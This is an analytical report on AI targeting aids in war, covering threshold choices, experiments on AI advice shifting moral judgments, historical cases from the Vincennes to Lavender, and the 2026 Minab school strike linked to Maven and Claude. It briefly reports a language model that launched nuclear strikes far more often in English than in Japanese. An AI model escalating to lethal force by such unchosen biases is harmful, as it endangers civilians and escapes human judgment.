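In the fictional strike in Section 1, a risk score of seven out of ten was enough for the unit to treat a man as an enemy fighter. If the scores were accurate probabilities, that threshold would imply that killing a civilian is about 2.3 times as bad as letting a fighter go. If only half the people with that score were fighters, the threshold would imply that the two errors are equally bad, though nobody had chosen that weighting. A unit that misjudges its software's accuracy can therefore end up acting on values its commanders don't hold.

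Engineers may choose the default confidence level, but commanders can be responsible for the final setting. Kahn and colleagues write that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted.

The way a system displays its results involves similar choices. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the Army psychologist Michael Hay describes Habsora, an Israeli system that produces target lists with colour-coded estimates of collateral damage. Someone has to decide how many expected deaths change the colour, and a hurried operator may take the colour as a final judgement. Hay wants the Army to test whether soldiers respond differently to colours, confidence scores and ranked lists. Ranking rules matter most when a cell has time to review only the top of a list. If the rule puts a target's importance above the certainty of its identification, important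 targets with doubtful identifications get reviewed, and perhaps struck, first.

A developer who builds a single limit on civilian deaths into a system also replaces the judgments of many people who disagree. Any limit would be too loose for some of them and too strict for others. In the dilemma that Tossell and colleagues gave to US cadets, 61 percent at first chose some compromise between soldiers' and civilians' lives. The rest split almost evenly between saving all the soldiers and saving all the civilians. In Lushenko's survey, one officer would accept civilian deaths if the AI saved at least as many US soldiers. On average, officers' trust fell once more than 20 to 22 civilians died, even when the AI contributed a lot to the mission.

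A limit on civilian deaths per strike can also allow more deaths in total without anyone changing it. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how decision support influences human judgment from how it affects the number of lawful targets that forces can find and attack. Suppose the rules allow up to five expected civilian deaths per strike. They would then allow up to 50 expected deaths a day for a staff that can prepare ten strikes a day, and up to 500 for a staff that can prepare a hundred. The people who set the limit may have assumed the slower pace.

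A system can't score or rank targets without these choices, so their existence doesn't need testing. An experiment could measure how often operators override a setting they disagree with.

### Advice that changes moral judgments

Advice can also change what people think is right. The cadets in Tossell and colleagues' study chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers (about 6 million deaths in total) to sacrificing all the civilians (about 4 million). When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, the median choice moved one step towards sacrificing civilians. When it then recommended protecting civilians, the median moved back. The effect sizes (r) were 0.58 and 0.65, both large by the usual convention.

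Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first recommendation, 53 percent returned to their original answer after the second. Tossell and colleagues say the rest made a lasting change. But the cadets gave all three answers as part of one task, so the study can't show whether any effect lasted even a day. About a third of all the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they were at the start, and only one ended up less protective. Every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order, so this shift may reflect the influence of the later advice, or a belief about civilians they already held.

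Few of the cadets saw themselves as obeying the adviser, and at most 8 percent of their explanations at either stage described doing so. Some cadets with a robot adviser wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, yet the robot had about as much influence as the human adviser. Tossell and colleagues suggest that the advice changed how much weight cadets gave to each consideration. If so, asking officers whether they defer to AI won't reveal how much it influences them.

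*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) tested AI advice that consistently leaned one way. Cadets playing drone operators decided whether to attack, either without an AI or with help from an aggressive or conservative one. The AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, where they had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. The similar experiment on time pressure in Section 3 reported no such influence, perhaps because its AI didn't consistently lean one way.

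These two studies are direct military evidence that advice can change moral choices in the short term. Neither tested a language model that produces arguments for a choice over a long conversation, so any claim about such models in a headquarters is an inference. Tossell and colleagues cite research outside the military in which even text-only systems swayed people's moral choices. Language models may also make officers' decisions more alike. Hay cites studies in which generative AI made each person's work more polished but made their solutions more similar. If thousands of officers consult one model, a slight bias towards attacking in that model could push all their decisions the same way, whereas the biases of a thousand human advisers would partly cancel out.

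The influence can also be beneficial. The robot's second recommendation led cadets to protect more civilians, and a military could build an adviser to raise such considerations when tired staff might forget them.

### Responsibility and the standard of care

Routine use could also change who feels responsible for a decision and how much checking a unit thinks is enough. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people, often unconsciously, let a machine decide because doing so spares them guilt if things go wrong.

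Military experiments provide some direct evidence on responsibility. In the Belgian experiment on time pressure, participants felt slightly less responsible when the AI gave advice. Cadets in the experiment with the aggressive and conservative AIs also felt less responsible with either one. But in the morally difficult cases, their scores increased on an implicit measure of agency, which captures people's sense of controlling their actions without asking them about it. People's reports may therefore differ from what they feel, and neither study shows that those who felt less responsible took less care.

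Evidence that delegation changes behaviour comes from civilians:

- In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people divided money between themselves and someone else. Those who chose to involve an AI gave the other person significantly less. People who normally care more about others were more likely to involve it, perhaps because acting selfishly without it would have made them feel worse.
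- Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development ran 13 experiments with over 8,000 people. According to Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism*, people cheated significantly more often when they could delegate the act to an AI. They cheated most readily when they only had to give the machine a goal and didn't have to spell out what it should do.

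Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) call machines in this role "moral proxies", through which people can carry out or disguise questionable acts. A commander who asks a system for "more targets" also gives it a goal without saying what to sacrifice for it. But the people in these experiments gained money by cheating and had no superior to answer to, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in an armed force.

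Automation can also change how a team works together. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used either paper checklists or electronic ones with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, crews with the electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less with each other before deciding. A targeting cell that stopped discussing its cases would lose one of its best chances to catch an error, even if its written procedure hadn't changed.

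A unit's standards could then slip gradually. Suppose reviewers spend five minutes on each target, and a busy week forces them down to three. They seldom learn whether a strike hit the right person, so nothing seems to go wrong, and three minutes becomes normal. New staff learn the shorter review as the correct one. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* argues, plausibly but without measurements, that judgment may become a matter of procedure when AI produces recommendations faster than people can question them, or when a force measures success by the speed and number of its strikes.

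Dobos and colleagues also discuss "moral deskilling", a term from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. The idea is that ethical judgment is a skill, and that soldiers who let software make hard decisions will get worse at making them.

The closest thing to a long-term test found no sign that routine use of AI lowers an organisation's standards. In Tossell and colleagues' study, cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months before they faced the dilemma, and the two groups' first answers were nearly identical. However, the researchers didn't measure the cadets' views before the three months began, and the study was too small to detect a slight difference. Three months in a course is also much shorter than a career. The claim that standards fall therefore rests mostly on civilian studies and on reasoning.

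### Whether software makes value choices easier to audit

Defenders of these systems can reply that armed forces have always had to make such choices, and that software at least records them. An officer's sense of being "sure enough" leaves no record, and it may change with fatigue or after the death of a friend. An inspector can look up a software system's numerical threshold, and could compare it between units, find out who changed it and when, and rerun last month's cases to see how many nominations a stricter setting would have removed.

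The Max Planck experiments give this reply some support. If people cheat less when they have to spell out their instructions, a commander who has to enter the number of civilian deaths they will accept might show more restraint than one who only sets a goal. The researcher Nils Köbis says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that interfaces should make it harder to hide behind the machine. Tossell and colleagues recommend that AI advisers present competing values side by side, which would make the choice visible to the person approving a strike and to anyone who inspects the decision later.

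But a record of the settings is only part of an audit. An inspector could learn from it that a unit used a threshold of 90 percent, but not whether nine in ten of the people just above that threshold were combatants. To check that, the inspector would need reliable information about who was killed. Even if a log showed that every strike stayed within its limit on civilian deaths, someone would still have to add up the deaths and judge whether the total was acceptable. Secrecy may also keep the record from everyone outside the force that chose the settings.

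The reply is strongest for thresholds, ranking rules and limits that someone has written down. It is much weaker for language models, because no line in their code specifies how they weigh a civilian's life against a soldier's. One model in Section 4 launched nuclear strikes far more often in English than in Japanese, and probably nobody chose that difference. An auditor would have to test such a model on many versions of the same targeting case to find out what values its answers reflect.

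## Records from earlier wars, 1988 to 2025

To find out how people used a system in combat, an auditor needs to know what the software showed, what its users did, and who or what the target really was. Official investigators knew much of this about the accidents of 1988 and 2003. Outsiders studying more recent AI systems have mostly had to rely on leaks, interviews and death counts.

### An airliner over the Persian Gulf

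On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, the Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which tracked aircraft by radar but left people to identify them.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found from the ship's data tapes that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily from take-off and broadcasting only a code that civilian aircraft use. But the crew told the ship's captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter and, 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, that it was descending. The investigators concluded that a captain who had relied on the system's data alone might not have fired.

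The F-14 label came from an operator who trusted the equipment but misunderstood which area it was checking. The operator had selected the airliner on a console as it took off. The symbol on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the console kept checking for identity codes near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. Bandar Abbas is also a military airfield, and a military aircraft on the ground there probably supplied the code. The crew didn't consider the correct data and reject them, although the error can look like too little reliance on a machine.

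The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The investigators, advised by Navy medical staff, thought the crew member making the reports had become convinced the aircraft was an F-14 and had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The crew member may also have confused the aircraft's range with its altitude. Three others agreed it was descending, but they may not have reached that view independently.

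*The Fog of War*, a Navy history (Cox, 2018), gives another explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy jet that really was descending. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. The investigators don't explain the reports this way, although Cox calls their account accurate. If Cox is right, the crew followed the system's output and its numbering misled them.

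The design of the displays also mattered, because the large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time. The investigators rated Aegis's performance as excellent but recommended adding altitude to those screens and finding a way to make the identity check follow the selected aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how militaries buy and develop software contributed to this accident and to others. The recommendations fit that argument better than an explanation based only on the crew's mistakes.

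A nearby frigate, USS Sides, is a clearer example of deference. According to Cox, its commander correctly judged the contact to be an airliner, partly because the frigate's own radar showed the aircraft climbing. But he assumed the Vincennes had a better picture from Aegis, so he didn't pass his judgment on.

Standing orders may have mattered more than any of these errors. When Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the investigation, he argued that the false F-14 report wasn't critical, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Rogers also had only about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, during a gun battle with Iranian boats. Crowe was defending the Navy, however, and had already publicly misstated the airliner's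 speed, altitude and flight path, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot is a highly automated US air-defence system that can shoot down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the system identified the Tornado as an incoming missile of a type that destroys air-defence systems. The crew followed its recommendation and fired, believing they were defending themselves.

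The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the performance of the Patriot missile system, whose crews had trained to trust its software. In its public summary, as SpaceNews reported, the board concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The board also criticised poor identification systems and a failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

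This is the clearest case of operators accepting a machine's mistake, but more sceptical crews might not have caught it either. In Section 3's experiments, people resisted wrong advice best when they had evidence of their own and the skill to read it. A crew that couldn't see what other sensors showed had little evidence to challenge the label and very little time. In a report for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the system for decades, describes the causes of the accidents as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

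Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the board called the system a "substantial success", according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, so about 18 percent of the targets they destroyed were friendly. Even a very low false-alarm rate could produce that share, because there were far more friendly aircraft in the sky than Iraqi missiles.

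Letting crews defer to the machine for missiles, when they have little time, and requiring more checks for aircraft wouldn't have saved the Tornado. How carefully people checked the software's classification would have depended on that same classification, and the software had already labelled the Tornado a missile.

A false identification can spread. In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which responded by bombing a radar.

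### The vehicle near Barisha

The first known strike that was linked to Project Maven's AI and reportedly harmed civilians took place during the October 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most US surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound near the Syrian village of Barisha. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack.

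Shabibi says the vehicle was carrying a farm worker named Barakat, whose two friends were driving him home. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that he was a civilian victim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

If the account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. But nothing in the published account suggests that Maven established whether the people inside were fighters, which was what mattered. It is also not known what else the commander had seen, how much time there was, or whether anyone treated the detection as a sign of hostility. Without those details, the case can't be used as evidence of automation bias. It does show that better detection can put more people at risk if the checks on who they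 are don't improve as well, since the vehicle might have gone unnoticed without Maven.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also compared US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Airwars has tracked reported US strikes and civilian casualties in the country since 2007. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the version of the analysis published by The Intercept. The deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

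| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | Over 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

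The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven of the earlier strikes (about 9) to one in five of the later ones (about 31). The rise may be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the underlying rate had been the same in both periods.

The timing of the extra strikes suggests that a change in the rules caused them, though AI could have caused some, since finding more targets is one of Maven's purposes. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities", and the government loosened the requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that US forces could now kill anyone they judged to be a member of the militant group al-Shabaab. Under President Obama, a suspected member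 usually also had to be a threat to the United States. According to Bot Mutiny, lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes, and the military used more contractors.

Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* reports that strikes in Somalia began to increase in July 2017, five months before Maven arrived. Amnesty International's counts, in the Mail & Guardian, rose from 14 strikes in 2016 to at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. The number therefore more than doubled in a year when Maven was present for at most the last month, then rose by about a third in Maven's first full year. In Yemen, Airwars counted 30 US strikes within a month of reports that the government had declared parts of the country areas of active hostilities. That was nearly as many as in all of 2016, and months before Maven went into use.

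Changed rules and more strikes could therefore explain the whole rise in civilian deaths, although nobody has shown that they do. The before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from AI's. Researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Intercept's article itself says that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible".

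The article also says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair objection to claims that these benefits are established. But the data can't rule out a benefit, because looser rules could have hidden it. Asked about the findings, Palantir said its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published response gives no figures to support this.

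According to Manson, Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent, and sometimes below 10 percent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Those numbers may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts, and Manson writes that mistakes there carried lower operational risks. The military may thus have tried out immature software where it expected fewer consequences for itself, which would be an organisational decision rather than a bias among operators.

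Even the number of deaths is disputed. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) show that the command had tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019 alone. The command tracked these allegations without necessarily accepting them, but its count of two is far below Airwars' minimum of 79 deaths.

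### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military has used two targeting systems in Gaza. Habsora, or the Gospel in English, searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that may belong to the enemy and recommends targets to an analyst. Lavender, according to press accounts, is a database that links individual men to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

The Gospel's main reported effect was to increase the supply of targets. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until early 2023, said the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but with the new system it produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. Other reports attribute only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in that war to the Gospel, so Kohavi's number may describe the output of the whole targeting division. By December 2023 the military said it had struck more than 22,000 targets in the new war, but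 it wasn't clear how many the Gospel had proposed.

According to an after-action report on the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank, the system had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded the intelligence that analysts examined and rejected. Without rejected cases, it is harder to train software to leave out harmless things, or to measure how often it flags them. The institute's vice president hoped that the military had since fixed this.

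Most of what is known about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets that shared the testimony with the Guardian. The officers said that Lavender had at one point listed as many as 37,000 men. The military approved its broad use after checking a sample of the list and finding it 90 percent accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 men would have been listed by mistake. But the published accounts don't explain how Lavender produced its list, and the error rate depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant.

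One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human", apart from supplying a stamp of approval. Another defended the practice, saying that a junior militant didn't justify the time and staff for a full check, so one accepted the AI's margin of error. This resembles automation bias, though the officers may not have overrated the software. People who know that about one name in ten is wrong and go ahead anyway have decided, or their commanders have, that the errors are acceptable.

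The officers also described decisions that would have killed many civilians even if Lavender had made no mistakes. Commanders treated men linked to Hamas's military wing as potential targets whatever their rank. Forces often attacked junior militants at home with unguided bombs that could destroy the whole house, because they didn't want to use scarce precision weapons on them. In earlier wars, by these accounts, staff discussed whether a person was a legitimate target and a legal adviser signed off. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, commanders pressed for more targets and the process became much faster. This fits Kahn and colleagues' point in Section 5 about the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

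The Israeli military disputes this account. It says it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It describes the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of people whom forces may attack. It adds that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

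The military's statement and the officers' accounts both describe software that brings together intelligence linking people to armed groups, and both say that a person reviews the result. They differ mainly about how thorough that review was. The statement describes what the military's directives required and the officers described what they did, so both could be partly true. Six anonymous officers aren't a representative sample, but they disclosed details that reflect badly on them, which makes their accounts more credible. Only case files and review times could settle how thorough the reviews were, and the military hasn't published them.

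The Israeli military personnel in Section 5's experiment were reluctant to follow AI recommendations. If the officers' accounts are accurate, members of the same armed forces approved Lavender's recommendations in seconds during the war. The two groups may have differed, but pressure from commanders could plausibly make people less hesitant in a targeting room than in an experiment.

### Deference, aversion and orders

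Of these people, the Patriot crews and the commander of the Sides deferred most clearly to a machine. The crews accepted a false label, while the commander kept quiet because of the information Aegis was supposed to have, without having seen it. A study of only a system's operators would miss the commander's kind of deference, which can silence people on other ships or in other units who have the right answer.

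None of the cases clearly shows algorithm aversion. The Vincennes comes closest, since correct data were available and the crew acted against them. But nobody on board is known to have distrusted Aegis, and the mistakes came from misreading it under stress. The captain couldn't see the altitude on the main screen, so better training in when to trust a machine might not have helped him.

In Gaza and Somalia, the best-supported explanations involve what commanders and governments ordered or allowed. One way to separate orders from bias is to imagine a more careful operator. A more careful officer reviewing Lavender's list might have rejected some names, but could not have spent 20 minutes on each without defying the demand for targets. The rules would also still have allowed attacks on family homes. In Somalia, a more careful analyst would still have had to apply the looser standard. On the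 Vincennes, by contrast, a more careful console operator might have noticed that the identity code came from the airfield.

The Patriot case belongs partly in both groups. The crews deferred to a largely automatic system, but the Army had given them that system and trained them to defer to it. Blaming only the crews' automation bias would leave the same training and system in place for the next crew.

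### What the records leave out

Secrecy limits what anyone can learn from recent wars. The US military classifies how many of its strikes in Iraq and Syria used Maven's algorithms. US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026), so it has published neither for at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026. An outsider repeating the Somalia analysis for these years would have even less official information to compare with local reports.

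The Vincennes is one of the best-documented cases because the ship recorded its data and the Navy published much of what it found. Investigators could reconstruct what each operator had selected and seen. Modern targeting software could presumably keep much fuller logs, but outsiders can't use them if the military keeps them secret. Even published findings can mislead at first, as Cox notes that the original public version of the Vincennes report left out the ship's entry into Iranian waters.

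The cases also lack a proper comparison. Measuring the rate of automation bias would require knowing how many wrong recommendations operators received and what share they accepted. For Lavender, there is a reported error rate but no count of the errors reviewers stopped. For the Patriot, there are two wrongful shootdowns but no public count of the false alarms crews correctly ignored. It is also unclear how many mistakes the same staff would have made without the software, though human targeting errors such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade show that they would have made some.

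Public reporting on the war in Ukraine offers little firm evidence about how often targeting software is wrong or how often its users overrule it, even though Ukraine's forces use AI widely, especially in drones. Claims that AI guidance helps drones hit their targets more often are not evidence on either point, because a drone can accurately hit a target that someone has misidentified.

Finally, people investigate disasters far more than successes. There is rarely an inquiry when an officer rejects a bad recommendation, or when software detects a family in time to stop a strike, which makes these systems look worse than they are. But some mistakes also go unnoticed, because a force that kills a civilian and records the person as a militant has no reason to investigate. That lowers the apparent error rate, and the public record isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

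## The 2026 Iran campaign and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran, which the US military named Operation Epic Fury. On the first morning, US cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Officials from several US agencies have since talked to reporters about how this happened, so the public record is fuller than it is for most strikes in Somalia or Gaza. But the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry by late November, and most of the details come from anonymous sources.

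### What Maven and Claude did

US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. They hit more than 1,000 on the first day, roughly three times that average. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives part of the White House's breakdown: over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets.

Staff used Maven throughout the targeting cycle described in Section 1. It proposed attack routes, units and weapons, and after a strike it could turn damage reports into a new target list in minutes. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a March Washington Post story in the Philadelphia Inquirer, adds that Maven suggested targets during the planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs the war, said that humans would always decide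 what to shoot.

AI also helped protect aircrews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, cites a general who credits AI with getting threat intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

Reports disagree about what Claude, the language model inside Maven, contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes its job as scanning and summarising documents.

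The more modest descriptions seem more likely to be accurate for buildings and bases, because the United States had been compiling lists of Iranian targets for decades. Albergotti's sources say that AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. Someone who watched Maven sort a thousand old entries by priority could easily have described it as suggesting a thousand targets. Outsiders can't tell how much of the first day's list depended on Claude without a log of what staff asked it and how it answered.

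### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. The Philadelphia Inquirer found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from 2017. The New York Times also noticed that the watchtowers near the building were gone and its walls were now blue and pink. Nobody has established exactly when the school opened.

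In 2019 a US intelligence analyst spotted the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the military's main database for developing targets. According to The Decoder, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

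The Decoder also cites a New York Times finding that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the fence and play area had appeared. It may have been recent enough to reveal the mistake if anyone had checked it for signs of the building's current use. But Albergotti points out that reviewers who didn't compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the military label.

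*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relays CNN's account of the last weeks before the war. Staff added hundreds of locations to the target list while senior Pentagon officials kept pressing officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most directly threatened US forces. They didn't get to many lower-priority targets, including the one in Minab, and some of those entries were based on ten-year-old information.

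Both databases carried warnings that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it, but senior commanders went ahead anyway. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two of the people who described this to CNN said the commanders did so for "expediency".

Several people could still have caught the error. Officers at Central Command produced the coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency entry that labelled the building a military target. They were responsible for checking the entry, with newer satellite images if it was old. US doctrine also includes an optional vetting step, in which staff test the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone started it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign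 would be unthinkable.

Legal advisers normally review a target too, and a three-star commander usually approves it. The public doesn't know who approved this target. A lawyer or general who saw only the database entry would have had no reason to object, so this was probably a shared-source error like the one in Belgrade.

Accounts differ on what the planners thought they were attacking. Most describe a naval facility. One of The Philadelphia Inquirer's sources said the list identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the area. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story, says the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, a detail missing from the other accounts. If planners were after the commander, the strike would look less like the result of a neglected entry on an old list, and the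 questions about who checked the target would change.

Staff cuts may have removed another check. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, lists a "gutted civilian-protection office" among the causes that Pentagon investigators found. People whose job is to look for schools near targets might well have found this one, though it is unclear whether the office would have reviewed this target even if fully staffed.

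### The strike and the number of dead

The missiles struck the school between 10.30 and 11.30 a.m. The war had begun about an hour earlier, and teachers were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. One father who had come for his sons, aged 7 and 8, was outside the front door when the first missile hit, and both boys died.

A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council investigated the strike. The activist outlet YAC News quotes the mission's report at length in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart, first the lower floor and then the upper one, where children had moved. The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact". The missiles therefore hit the location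 given in the target data, and a more accurate weapon would have hit the same building.

Counts of the dead run from about 156 to 182:

- The UN mission's figure is at least 156, most of them children. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) puts the number of children at about 120.
- In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 dead. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168, of whom more than 100 were under 12.
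- Iranian state media gave at least 175 in March. By July their figure was 168 children and 14 adults.

The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, so someone may have confused the two. The mission's count is later and comes from a body outside both governments, but its investigators couldn't enter Iran. UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) transcribes a statement in which the mission's chair said that its findings captured only part of the violations. "At least 156, including about 120 children" is probably the safest figure to use.

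### Human error, ignored warnings and reliance on Maven

In March, The New York Times reported that the military's preliminary inquiry had traced the strike to outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault, but officials thought this unlikely and called the mistake a common human error in wartime. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the people who compile target lists.

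These officials were mainly addressing where the false information came from, which doesn't explain why nobody stopped the error. They are probably right about the source, since the database entry had apparently gone out of date by 2017, the year the Pentagon founded Project Maven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg a later report that Maven recommended the site. That report doesn't contradict the officials, because Maven could have taken the old entry from the database, ranked it and recommended it.

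CNN's reports in July made "human error" seem too mild a description. A commander who approves a strike despite seeing a warning that the data are old has accepted a risk, which is more serious than an analyst's error in overlooking a playground. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) quotes one of CNN's sources as saying that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened.

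In September, Bloomberg described the findings of the unpublished Pentagon inquiry. According to the summary in Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the investigators found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI systems. ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television report on the same findings, adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the intelligence on potential targets.

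If those staff took the absence of a flag to mean that the data were sound, they made an error of omission, a kind of error that the experiments in Section 3 hardly tested. But the finding concerns "some" staff, and the public accounts don't connect them to this target.

Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. That can be true even if staff relied on Maven to identify those flaws. It matters more whether Palantir or the Pentagon had told users that Maven didn't check the age of its data, and neither has said so publicly either way. Users were careless if they knew, but if they didn't, the people who trained them and wrote their procedures share the blame.

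The July and September accounts are hard to reconcile. CNN's sources say the databases displayed warnings, while Bloomberg's say staff were waiting for Maven to raise them. The warnings may have stayed in the databases and not appeared on Maven's screen, which would be a design fault. Commanders may have seen the warnings while more junior staff relied on Maven, which would be a failure of command. Or the warnings may have covered so many Iranian targets that they no longer helped anyone pick out the worst entries. Only the full inquiry could show which of these happened.

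The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and that the United States had committed a war crime by launching it. According to Ynet, the mission held that failing to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was still a military objective went beyond negligence. The mission found that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

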